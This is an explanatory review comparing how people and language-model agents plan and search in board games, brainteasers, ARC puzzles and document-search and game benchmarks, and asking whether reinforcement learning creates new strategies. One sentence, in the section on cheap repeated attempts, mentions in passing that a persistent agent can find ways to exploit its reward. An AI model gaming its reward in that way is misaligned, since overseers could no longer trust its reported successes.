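Much of the disagreement disappears once "the base model could already do it" has a definite meaning. If it means that the base model gives the solution any probability above zero, then training never builds a new strategy. That definition is too loose, because it implies that AlphaGo Zero already knew how to play Go when it was still choosing moves at random and had about a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of making any particular sequence of moves over a full game.

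It is more useful to call a strategy old only if the base model can find it in a realistic number of attempts. By that standard, most of the gains in ordinary mathematics come from selecting old strategies, since the base model can usually match the trained model within a few hundred attempts. The shortcuts in the artificial language were out of the base model's practical reach, so they count as new. The same training method can therefore select old strategies in some cases and build new ones in others.

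The type of task partly explains the difference. Human text covers mathematics thoroughly, so the base model has probably already seen the useful methods for school and competition problems, and training can add little beyond better selection among them. Of the 48 questions that the second ProRL model newly solved, 39 were outside mathematics. The artificial language had no human solutions to copy, and its length limit made the obvious method fail, so training strongly favored finding another.

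Longer training helps only in some cases. Du and colleagues found that it produced the merged steps and the later gain. But when Wu and colleagues followed a different model through 300 steps of training on competition problems, the number of newly solved questions fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number it could no longer solve rose from 22 to 61. Training for longer on problems where an old strategy already works may only make the model rely on that strategy more.

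Many failed attempts don't prove that a model lacks a strategy, either. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, found that a model often keeps returning to one strategy for a given problem and leaves others that it could use untried, so a thousand attempts may all test the same idea. They also found that some of these neglected strategies become harder to bring out as training goes on, before the model has learned to use them on its own. This could explain some of the losses that Wu and colleagues counted.

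None of these experiments shows a language model inventing a strategy in the strict sense. Selection has the most evidence, and there is good evidence for combination in a few artificial tasks.

### Small models and leading ones

All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used models with fewer than 10 billion. Leading agents start from much larger base models and train for longer, on tasks where they can run code and react to the results. It isn't clear whether these differences make reinforcement learning more likely to select old strategies or to build new ones. A larger base model starts with more strategies to select from, but it also has more parts to combine into new ones.

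Comparing models of different sizes doesn't settle whether training builds new strategies. In Wu and colleagues' tests, two models with 14 billion parameters gained 8 and 16 questions and lost 23 each, while a model with 1 billion gained 83 and lost 104. The larger models changed less, but they already solved most of the questions before training, so there was less for training to add. The earlier finding that trained agents solve more tasks than their base models, even when both get many attempts, suggests that practice with feedback at each step may do more than training on single answers. Yue and colleagues also suggest that this kind of practice could overcome the limit they found.

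Outsiders mostly can't run the test on leading models, because companies rarely release the base versions. It would also be expensive, since 1,024 attempts at a single task would take more than 100 million tokens if each were as long as an attempt by Xiaomi's agents in training. So no one outside OpenAI can say whether its proof about fluid flow combined steps that the base model would have produced anyway, or needed a step that the base model would not have produced.

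A better experiment would train two large base models on data the researchers control. The researchers would choose a strategy made of several steps and remove every example of the whole strategy from both models' data. The first model's data would keep examples of each step, while the second's would also leave out one of the steps. Both models would then go through the same long period of reinforcement learning on problems that need the strategy. If reinforcement learning only selects existing strategies, neither model should learn this one. If it can combine known steps, the first model should learn it, and if it can also invent missing steps, both should.

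The researchers would need to classify the methods in the transcripts as well as count right answers. They would also need to give the base models extra room to write, so that they don't mistake the effect of a length limit for a lack of ability. They could also measure probabilities far too small to find by ordinary sampling, by estimating each stage of a solution separately. Suppose a base model reaches the first stage in one of 100 attempts, the second in one of 100 attempts that start from the first, and the end in one of 100 that start from the second. Its chance of completing the solution by that route is about one in a million, and a few thousand attempts, divided among the three stages, would be enough to estimate it.

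## How people and models search in games and puzzles

To compare how people and models solve problems, researchers need records of both working on the same problems. Many of the most detailed records come from board games and puzzles.

### How far ahead people look

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move in a position he gave them. Grandmasters chose better moves than strong amateurs but did not look much further ahead. They were also far better at rebuilding a position from memory after seeing it for a few seconds. William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the memory test in 1973 and added positions with the pieces placed at random. The experts' advantage almost disappeared in the random positions, so it seems to come from recognising familiar patterns.

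Psychologists still disagree about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead, a debate that *Searching for answers* (2023) describes as important for AI too. Chess is so complicated that researchers have struggled to build models that accurately predict individual players' moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used a simpler game, four-in-a-row, in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins.

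Researchers wrote a program that imitates a human player. It scores a position by counting features such as two or three pieces in a row, then explores the most promising continuations and drops the poor ones. It also skips some features at random, as an inattentive person might. After the researchers fitted the program to each of 40 players, it predicted 41% of the moves left out of the fitting. Observers who knew the game and watched short clips could tell the program from people only 55% of the time.

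The program matched people best when it planned four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Thirty people who played over five sessions gained about 90 Elo points, enough for an expected score of 63% against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. They found the same two changes in 1,000 users of a mobile app. But players given 20 seconds a move instead of five planned further ahead and played no better, possibly because they also overlooked more.

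Pattern recognition may help players look further ahead. Stronger players were better at remembering the features that the program counts. If they also recognise these features faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time.

The figure of four to six moves was inferred from people's choices. Players gave lower numbers when describing their own planning, as did earlier studies. The program often kept searching after its choice was settled, and a version that stopped earlier gave a lower estimate. The later moves in a plan are also vaguer than the first few.

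People look less far ahead when they are new to a game or when a problem needs only a few steps. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play unfamiliar board games once each. A program that looked one move ahead predicted their choices better than one that searched about five moves deep, although the gap narrowed late in the game. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, the puzzles required planning between one and eight steps ahead, and people's first plans best matched a planner that looked exactly as far as each puzzle required.

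### Turning transcripts into search trees

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against each other. Full reasoning was available for only 14 of them, some of which were the same model at different settings. The other 13, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, returned at most a summary that left out the intermediate steps. The analysis therefore covers 9,696 transcripts from those 14 models, most of which date from 2025.

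GPT-5 converted each transcript into a search tree. For example, if a model considers a move in the centre and two replies to it, then mentions a corner move without taking it further, its tree has two first moves, with two replies under the centre move. To check the method, a person built trees by hand for 140 transcripts. GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the handmade ones in 98.6% of cases and matched them exactly in 75%, and most of the mismatches were small.

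The models looked an average of 1.78 moves ahead at the deepest point of each tree, with averages for individual models ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. The search was thin in the 140 trees built by hand, which contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies and 164 later moves, or about six first moves and one or two replies per transcript. At least three quarters of the first moves had no reply under them.

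Models with larger trees won more often. Chen and colleagues separated breadth, the number of first moves considered, from depth. Breadth predicted a model's win rate, and depth added nothing to the prediction once they accounted for breadth. This is suggestive, but 14 models is a small sample, and the ones that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply. The evidence that additional reasoning helps is stronger. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, built larger trees and won more often at high effort than at medium.

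The gap between 1.78 moves for models and four to six for people is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues measured depth from what the models wrote, while van Opheusden and colleagues inferred it from people's moves. People's own reports would give a smaller gap, and a model might look ahead in its internal computation without writing anything down. Testing how the moves in each tree affect the choice is more informative than comparing depths.

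### Whether looking ahead changes the move

Chen and colleagues compared two rules for predicting a model's move from its tree. Both use a score, h(s), for how good a position s looks to the model. The score counts pieces near the centre and lines of two, three or four, and subtracts the opponent's from the model's own. The one-step rule scores each first move by the position it leads to:

V(move) = h(position after the move)

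The full-tree rule uses everything in the tree. It starts from the last positions the model considered and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move:

V(s) = h(s), if the tree goes no further than s
V(s) = the lowest V among the next positions, if the opponent moves next
V(s) = the highest V among the next positions, if the model moves next

Suppose a model considers moves A and B, and two replies to each.

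| First move | Score after the move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | One-step value | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | −4 | 5 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Move A looks better until the opponent finds the second reply. To turn values into predictions, the researchers used this formula:

probability of A = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

The two rules can make opposite predictions from the same transcript. Here, the one-step rule gives A a probability of 88%, while the full-tree rule gives B a probability of more than 99%.

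The one-step rule fitted the choices of all 13 models that had enough usable trees. On the turns where the rules disagreed and one of them was right, the one-step rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. But van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search predicted people's moves in the same game better than a one-step rule did.

A third rule mixes the two:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (best value from further down the tree)

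γ is the weight given to looking ahead, from 0 for the one-step rule to 1 for the full-tree rule. "Best" means best for whoever moves next. In the example, the prediction switches from A to B once γ passes about 0.29. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. The researchers repeated the test with a more general way of scoring positions, in case the original method favoured the one-step rule. This time γ was zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so some models may make limited use of the deeper moves.

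A player that looks only one move ahead can still defend. If the opponent has three in a row, blocking the line improves the score right away, so the model doesn't have to simulate the opponent completing it. The models whose choices gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

Chen and colleagues also edited the transcripts of three models and had each model choose again from its edited transcript, without further reasoning. Deleting only the paragraphs that announced the final decision changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. They then also deleted everything about the chosen move and restored it in stages.

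| Further change to the transcript | Model 1 changed its move | Model 2 changed its move | Model 3 changed its move |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paragraphs on the chosen move deleted | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Paragraphs on the move itself restored | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Paragraphs on the opponent's replies also restored | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Largest discussion of another move deleted instead | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

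The written reasoning clearly affected the move, but the paragraphs about replies made little difference once the other paragraphs were restored. This test could understate the effect of looking ahead. A restored paragraph might contain a verdict on the strongest move that the model reached by considering the replies. The comparison of the two rules is better evidence on this point, because verdicts based on the replies should have made the full-tree rule more accurate.

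Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations. A model may be unable to carry information from deep in a long transcript back to the first move, or it may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. It may also be sensible to ignore the deeper moves, because a model that often misreads the board after two imagined moves would play worse if it relied on those positions.

The trees are still useful for prediction. Knowing which first moves a model considered made its choice much easier to predict when there were only a few, but added little to a simple scoring of every legal move when there were many.

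### Brute force on brainteasers

Many puzzles, unlike four-in-a-row, have a trick that makes searching unnecessary. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers from a puzzle website, each with a human-written solution. They defined brute force as systematically trying possibilities until one works, and a creative solution as one that uses an insight to make the problem smaller.

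In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, up to a million. The clues imply that Sue has 7/5 as much as Sandy, and that moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's. OpenAI's o3 worked out the ratio and then checked possible amounts until one matched the clues. If Sue has 7n dollars and Sandy has 5n, a search upwards from n = 1 reaches the answer at n = 76,923.

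When told to avoid brute force, o3 wrote the moving digit as algebra. Let d be the first digit of Sue's amount, R the number formed by the rest, and n the number of digits. Sue then has d × 10ⁿ⁻¹ + R dollars, and Sandy has 10R + d. Putting these into the ratio gives:

R = d × (5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7) / 65

R must be a whole number, so there are only a few lengths to check. The solution is n = 6 and d = 5, which gives Sue 538,461 dollars and Sandy 384,615.

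Han and colleagues used o3 to label each solution as brute force or not. The table gives the share of all puzzles on which either the model's solution or the person's, but not both, used brute force.

| Model | Maths: only the model | Maths: only the person | Logic: only the model | Logic: only the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.2% | 3.6% | 32.4% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 3.2% |
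| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.0% | 7.2% | 13.7% | 6.8% |
| o3 | 9.5% | 7.5% | 15.9% | 6.5% |
| o3, with a hint and told to avoid brute force | 3.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 7.4% |

All the models sometimes used brute force where the person had found a better method, but not on most puzzles. With a hint and the instruction, o3's solutions used brute force less often than the human ones. A model's strategy can therefore depend heavily on the wording of the request, and a forecast that ignores it could easily be wrong.

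Without hints or special instructions, DeepSeek-V3 used brute force on 85% of arithmetic puzzles and 21% of geometry puzzles, while o3 used it on 26% and 4%, respectively. Arithmetic puzzles often have a limited range of numbers to try, so trying them all takes little computation. Models also used brute force more often on puzzles where they couldn't accurately summarise the human solution, which suggests that they use it when they can't work out the insight.

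In one case, o3 had the right clue to a puzzle but used it too late. The puzzle was about a six-digit number, and one long clue involved the total of six rearrangements of its digits. Each digit appears once in every place, so the total is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. The human solution began with this clue because it rules out most candidates immediately. People solving DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT likewise started from the most constrained column. o3 left the long clue until last and added up the rearrangements directly.

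These rates probably exaggerate the difference between people and models. People who post puzzle solutions usually leave out their failed attempts, so the human solutions show how people explain an answer, not how they found it. The comparison between models has a similar problem. DeepSeek-R1 used brute force less than half as often as DeepSeek-V3, but R1 reasons at length before it answers, so its final solution may leave out trial and error that V3 would show. The lower rate therefore doesn't establish that reinforcement learning on reasoning leads models away from brute force. OpenAI doesn't release o3's full reasoning, so o3's solutions may also leave out trial and error.

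### How long people and models keep trying

A solver also has to decide when to stop. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared how long people and six openly available reasoning models spent on the same problems, measured in seconds for people and tokens for models. The main test used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid.

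Problems that took people longer also tended to take models longer, though the correlations were modest, at 0.16 to 0.30. But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

The pattern was similar on questions about everyday physical and social situations, although the difference for people could be due to chance. It was less clear on a test of relational reasoning. When Wang analysed people and models separately on that test, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both, but each model made only five to eight errors.

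Some people seem to give up early. In the fastest quarter of failed human attempts at ARC, people made a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Models' failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful ones of the same length. On the test about relations, they also contained more repeated phrases. So a longer transcript doesn't necessarily mean the model considered more possibilities.

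Wang explains stopping in terms of costs and benefits. It makes sense to continue as long as

expected improvement from another step > cost of that step

Each step takes people time and effort, so they have a reason to abandon a problem that looks hopeless. A model trained only on whether its answer is right loses nothing by writing more, unless its developers add a penalty for length. This could explain the difference, but it can't be tested with Wang's data.

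The data include only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so they compare different models, after allowing for how much each usually writes. They don't show that a model does worse on a puzzle when it writes more. Hägele and colleagues' study of consistency, which collected repeated answers, found that a model's longer answers to a science question were about as accurate as its shorter ones. A long transcript may mostly be a sign that the problem is hard for that model. If so, transcript length would still help predict whether an attempt will succeed, but cutting the attempt short wouldn't necessarily improve the result.

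### Mistakes that people and models share

The strongest evidence of similarity between people and models comes from their wrong answers. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the rule behind each wrong answer that a person or model gave to an ARC puzzle. They started with a short program that solved the puzzle correctly and had a language model suggest changes to a few lines. They kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the same wrong answer. This worked for 49% of the human errors they analysed and for 52% to 63% of the models' errors, depending on the model.

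In one puzzle, the solver must colour the odd one out red and every other shape blue. The most common wrong answer fits a program that makes the rightmost shape red instead. That program works for the first two examples but fails on the third.

Partial rules, which fit some but not all of the examples, accounted for about 21% of the reconstructed human errors. For models, the share ranged from 20% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort to 40% for Qwen3.5-27B. On one of the two sets of puzzles, 41% of people's partial rules fitted the first example or examples, while only 17% fitted the last. One would expect this if people check the examples in order and stop once a rule seems good enough, which is a form of satisficing. Among the models, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort showed a similar preference, so the others may have arrived at partial rules differently.

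Both people and models also used rules that were too simple. The researchers measured this by how much shorter the reconstructed programs were than the correct ones. Their method tends to shorten programs anyway, so they subtracted the shortening they got when they applied it to correct answers. On the same set of puzzles, human errors came out about 14 percentage points shorter. The models varied with their accuracy:

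| Model | Puzzles solved | Extra shortening | Score for telling its errors from people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9 points | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6 points | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3 points | 0.68–0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3 points | 0.68–0.77 |

The last column shows how well three simple classifiers could separate a model's errors from human errors on the same puzzle. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The range of 0.68 to 0.77 covers medium and low effort together. People solved about 60% of the puzzles on one attempt. The classifiers were not reliably better than chance for the two models that did better than people.

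This counts against the idea that a model's methods must become less human as it overtakes people. But the method only searches for rules close to the correct one, so it leaves out roughly half the errors, including any that came from a very strange rule. The classifiers were also given only the operations each program had gained or lost. Even this limited information showed that models were more likely to add arithmetic the puzzle didn't need, while people were more likely to leave out a single step of drawing or colouring. Two solvers can also reach the same wrong rule through very different searches.

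People and models also differed in which puzzles they failed. Across 400 puzzles, people's success rates had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.34 with each model's, while the correlations among models were 0.49 to 0.82. The second range is partly inflated because three of the four models were GPT-OSS-120B at different levels of effort. Still, how difficult people find a puzzle is a weak guide to whether a model will solve it, and another model's results would probably be a better one. When a model does fail, however, human errors may give a fair idea of what its wrong answer will look like.

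### What counts as exhaustive search

In these studies, only the brute-force approach to brainteasers comes close to exhaustive search. Checking one amount of money after another until the clues fit would eventually cover every possibility, just as a computer can list every arrangement of the Tower of Hanoi.

The search in four-in-a-row was far from exhaustive. An empty board allows 36 first moves and 1,260 combinations of a move and a reply, but a typical transcript covered about six first moves and one or two replies. The search was broad only relative to its depth, and it was much closer to a beginner's than to a conventional chess engine's. The long failed attempts on ARC don't count as exhaustive either, since a model can keep writing without trying anything new.

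A solver that checks every possibility will find the answer if there is one and it has enough time, but a broad, shallow search gives no such guarantee. If the one-step rule describes these models correctly, they should be easy to trap with a move that looks good at once but allows a strong reply, like move A in the example. The tournament didn't test this prediction against an opponent who set such traps on purpose, because it only matched language models against each other. The prediction also applies only to the models that showed their full reasoning. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the others that returned summaries may search differently.

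## How people and agents search in long tasks

A solver can do little with a brainteaser except think, but an agent on a longer task can also search documents or run code. An agent can often do this with far less time and effort than a person, so a search that would be wasteful for a person may be sensible for an agent.

### When trying everything makes sense

Suppose one of the last 200 changes to a program broke it. A careful solver tests the version halfway through, learns which half contains the fault, and keeps halving until it finds the change, in at most eight tests. Another solver tests all 200 versions. Say a person paid $50 an hour takes three minutes per test. An agent can run 50 tests at once, each taking 30 seconds and costing one cent.

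| Method | Person's cost | Person's time | Agent's cost | Agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving (8 tests) | $20 | 24 minutes | $0.08 | 4 minutes |
| Testing all 200 | $500 | 10 hours | $2 | 2 minutes |

Testing everything costs both solvers 25 times as much as halving, but for the agent the difference is less than two dollars. Testing everything is also faster for the agent, because each test in the halving method has to wait for the previous result. The agent doesn't get tired or careless by the 150th test, either. Someone reading its transcript might conclude that it hadn't thought of halving, when it had chosen the faster method.

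When each attempt costs less, it also makes sense to stop later. Wang's rule was to continue as long as the expected improvement is worth more than it costs. Suppose a right answer is worth one dollar, and one more search takes 50 cents' worth of a person's time but costs an agent two cents. The person should search again only if this would raise the chance of a right answer by more than 50 percentage points, while the agent needs a gain of just over two points. An agent that follows this rule will therefore make many searches that probably won't help, and will spend a lot of effort on questions it ends up getting wrong.

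This reasoning assumes that a failed attempt does no harm and that the agent can recognise a success. Testing 200 versions of a program is harmless, unlike sending 200 different emails to a customer. An agent that keeps trying can also find ways to exploit its reward.

### Searching 800 documents

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of people and agents on this kind of task. It introduces MADQA, a set of 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDF documents totalling 18,619 pages, including tax filings, restaurant menus and police reports. About 17% of the questions need evidence from more than one page. One asks for the total excess revenue from building permits in Minnesota from 2014 to 2019. No single document covers the whole period, so the solver has to find two reports and add up the figures.

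People and agents answered the same 500 questions using the same keyword search engine. An agent sent a query, received images of the five best-matching pages, and then either answered or searched again, for up to ten rounds. The researchers logged every query people sent and every page they viewed.

People and the best agent, which used Gemini 3 Pro, both got 82.2% right. People who received the right pages in advance got 99.4%, so the main difficulty was finding the evidence. The researchers chose the 500 questions partly based on the results of 16 models, and reserved a fifth of the places for questions that few or none of those models could answer. This probably made the test harder for agents than a random sample would have been.

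People answered about 50% of the questions correctly on their first query, compared with about 12% for Gemini 3 Pro. *Accuracy at What Cost?* (2026), a post from Snowflake, the data company where Borchmann works, reports that people typically needed one or two rounds of search and agents needed up to nine, or roughly five times the effort. The average difference is probably smaller, because this compares a typical number for people with a maximum for agents.

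People's first query found the right document about 80% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's did so about 70% of the time, but Gemini seldom gave a correct answer at that point. The test's design may explain part of this. People could open a document and page through it without sending another query, whereas the agent saw only the pages that its searches returned. The agent was also told that the answer was definitely in the documents, was not asked to keep searches to a minimum, and had ten rounds available, so it had little reason to answer after one.

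People and Gemini 3 Pro both solved about 360 of the 500 questions and both failed on 33. People alone solved 54, and Gemini alone solved 53. Borchmann and colleagues write that people and agents succeed on "largely different questions", but this description fits their failures better. People and Gemini differed on 107 questions, compared with about 145 if their results had been unrelated. Pairs of models with similar accuracy agreed more often than people and Gemini did, so another model's results would predict an agent's failures better than people's results would, as with the ARC puzzles.

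People and Gemini also failed for different reasons. When only people got a question wrong, 64% of the time they had found the right page but misread it or misunderstood the question. One person, asked which trousers a dress code did not allow, listed the ones it allowed. When only Gemini got a question wrong, it made this kind of mistake 43% of the time, and another 43% of the time it never found the right document.

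### Effort against accuracy

To measure how effort relates to success, Borchmann and colleagues sort a solver's questions from the fewest searches to the most. They then go through them in order and keep a running total:

running total = sum of (result − solver's average accuracy)

A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The total starts at 0, and the solver's score is the highest value it reaches minus the lowest. This is known as the Kuiper statistic. Here is how it works for two solvers who each get three of five questions right, so that a right answer adds 0.4 and a wrong one subtracts 0.6:

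| Searches used | Solver A | A's running total | Solver B | B's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.4 | right | 0.4 |
| 1 | right | 0.8 | wrong | −0.2 |
| 2 | right | 1.2 | right | 0.2 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.6 | wrong | −0.4 |
| 9 | wrong | 0 | right | 0 |

A high score usually means a solver's longest searches tend to fail. Solver A, which scores 1.2, made 13 of its 17 searches on questions it got wrong. Solver B, which scores 0.8, made only five searches on questions it got wrong.

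On the measure of how effort relates to accuracy, people scored 14.6 over the 500 questions, and the agents scored between 22.9 and 73.2. A solver with 82% accuracy would score about 10 even if effort and accuracy were unrelated, so people's score is little evidence of a link. Gemini 3 Pro's search agent scored 25.8, and its longer searches failed more often than its shorter ones.

However, the statistic doesn't measure waste. Solver A would still have scored 1.2 if it had used ten times as many searches on every question. The agent with the best score, 22.9, was a version of Gemini 3 Pro that wrote code to work through the whole collection instead of using the search engine, and it got only 73.8% of the questions right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed more than 270 million tokens when it worked this way. *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections*, a 2026 conference talk, reports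 that this cost $850 for 70% accuracy, compared with $45 for 80% when the same model used the search engine.

The statistic can also make sensible persistence look like a fault. An agent whose searches use very few resources should keep trying on hard questions, and because it will still fail on many of them, its score will be high.

### What agents do after a failed search

The transcripts give more direct evidence of how agents search. Borchmann and colleagues analysed 17 search agents from five model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. People's first queries missed the right document on 118 questions, while most agents' first queries missed it on 250 to 380.

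Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro went on to find the document in more than 90% of these cases, about as often as people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 56%, and GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, in 12%.

The researchers also measured how much each query differed in meaning from the one before, on a scale where 0 means no change. Claude Sonnet 4.5's queries changed by 0.38 on average and GPT-4.1 Nano's by 0.10. Agents that changed their queries more were also more accurate. A stronger model may be better at both varying its queries and finding the answer, but small changes could also reduce accuracy because a nearly identical query tends to return the same pages.

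Besides looping, GPT-4.1 Nano gave up too early, leaving 48% of the questions unanswered.

### ARC-AGI-3

MADQA barely penalises extra searching, whereas ARC-AGI-3 penalises every unnecessary action. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 small games made up of coloured grids. The player gets no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. Each game has at least six levels, which get harder. The developers ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps to make sure luck alone could not beat any level after the first.

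The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline. The Decoder, a news site, reported at the launch in March 2026 that the score squares the ratio of baseline actions to agent actions, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only actions that change the game count, so an agent can reason for any length of time without losing points.

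Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written solution to the game, and a person then checked the findings. The most common failure was to notice what a button did without working out how to use it to solve the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth action that one button turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it had to turn the container before pouring.

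The two models also changed plans in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and keep acting on it. In one game, it beat the first level in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, then carried the mistake into the second level and got stuck. GPT-5.5 kept switching theories. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Both models relied too much on games they knew from human text. ARC Prize doesn't report how often each failure occurred, and GPT-5.5's replays came from a special mode that asked it to explain itself.

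These findings went out of date within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9%. At its highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that agents would still need more actions than people even when they won. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%.

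Part of this improvement came from letting models keep their earlier reasoning. In ARC Prize's standard test, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. At its highest effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in this test and 98.6% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between actions. On games it solved both ways, it used half as many tokens when its reasoning was kept. Some of the repeated work in older transcripts may therefore have come from lost reasoning rather than poor planning. But memory doesn't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had scored only 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder.

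In the replays, GPT-6 Astra plans in a compact notation of its own. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a coloured part of the game and the second gives its new length. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, added rules for fighting and for moving guards, and checked the program's predictions against the game.

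A program like this can try thousands of routes before the agent makes a move, so the action count would be low even if the agent had found its route by exhaustive search. The runs behind the main scores did not use this set-up, but a model can also go through many possibilities in its hidden reasoning. The scores therefore show that GPT-6 Astra needed little experience of a game to win it, but they don't measure how many possibilities it considered.

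### Poor planning or cheap attempts

The agents in MADQA may search heavily because they plan badly and compensate with more searches, or because attempts take little effort and it makes sense to try many.

The prices of the best search agents support the second reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 45 dollars for 500 questions, or nine cents each. People took 3.3 minutes per question on average, which would cost 1.65 dollars at 30 dollars an hour. The agent's accuracy (80.6%) was nearly as high as people's, at about a twentieth of the price, so there was little reason to limit its searches.

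The first reading fits the weaker agents better. A search that returns the same pages as the last one is wasted, even if it is cheap. This reading also fits the version of Claude that worked through the collection with code, which cost about $1.70 per question, roughly as much as a person, but got fewer answers right. In ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had enough attempts but misunderstood the game, and more attempts based on the wrong idea would probably not have helped.

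Both readings can be true of the same agent. If an agent is poor at choosing its first query and its searches use few resources, searching repeatedly is the sensible way to compensate, though the agent would still do better if it planned well.

Attempts aren't always cheap for agents, however. ARC Prize paid people about 13 dollars per game they attempted, plus five dollars if they completed it. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run cost 17,332 dollars. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives the size of the test set as 55 games, which makes about 315 dollars per game. At that price, Astra had more reason than a person to avoid wasted moves, and more careful reasoning seems to have paid for itself. These are its results with its reasoning preserved:

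| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The cost fell at every step, by 26% in total, while the score hardly changed. This is probably because the model has to process the game again for each action, so a plan that saves actions also saves money. Knowing how much planning and trial and error each cost in a particular task should therefore help predict which one an agent will use.

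### Whether newer models search less

The best models of late 2026 clearly take fewer actions in ARC-AGI-3 than people do. It is harder to tell whether they search less than older models for the same result, because the older models seldom achieved it. Several recent models still do badly, including Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.8% in October 2026, and Grok 4.7, which scored 10% in September.

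MADQA's results cover models up to December 2025 and don't show steady progress. GPT-5.2 was less accurate (67.8%) than GPT-5 (77.7%), which was released four months earlier. Its effort score was also worse (64.8 against 52.6).

A better test would give several generations of models the same tasks, all of which the older models could solve. Researchers would record every search and action, the length of the reasoning, and the number of candidates tried by any program a model wrote. If newer models took fewer actions but tried just as many candidates in their reasoning or programs, they would be searching as much as before, only in ways the action count doesn't include.

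Researchers could also penalize each search to test whether an agent searches a lot because it plans poorly or because extra searches are a sensible way to find the answer. They might tell the agent that each search loses it a twentieth of the points for a right answer, then raise the penalty to a fifth. An agent that searches a lot only because the penalty is small should search less as it rises, and lose little accuracy at first. An agent that uses many searches to make up for poor planning would either keep searching or become much less accurate. Researchers could run a similar test on people by paying them enough for each right answer to make a long search worthwhile. If people then searched as much as agents do, the difference in MADQA would have more to do with incentives than with how people and agents think.

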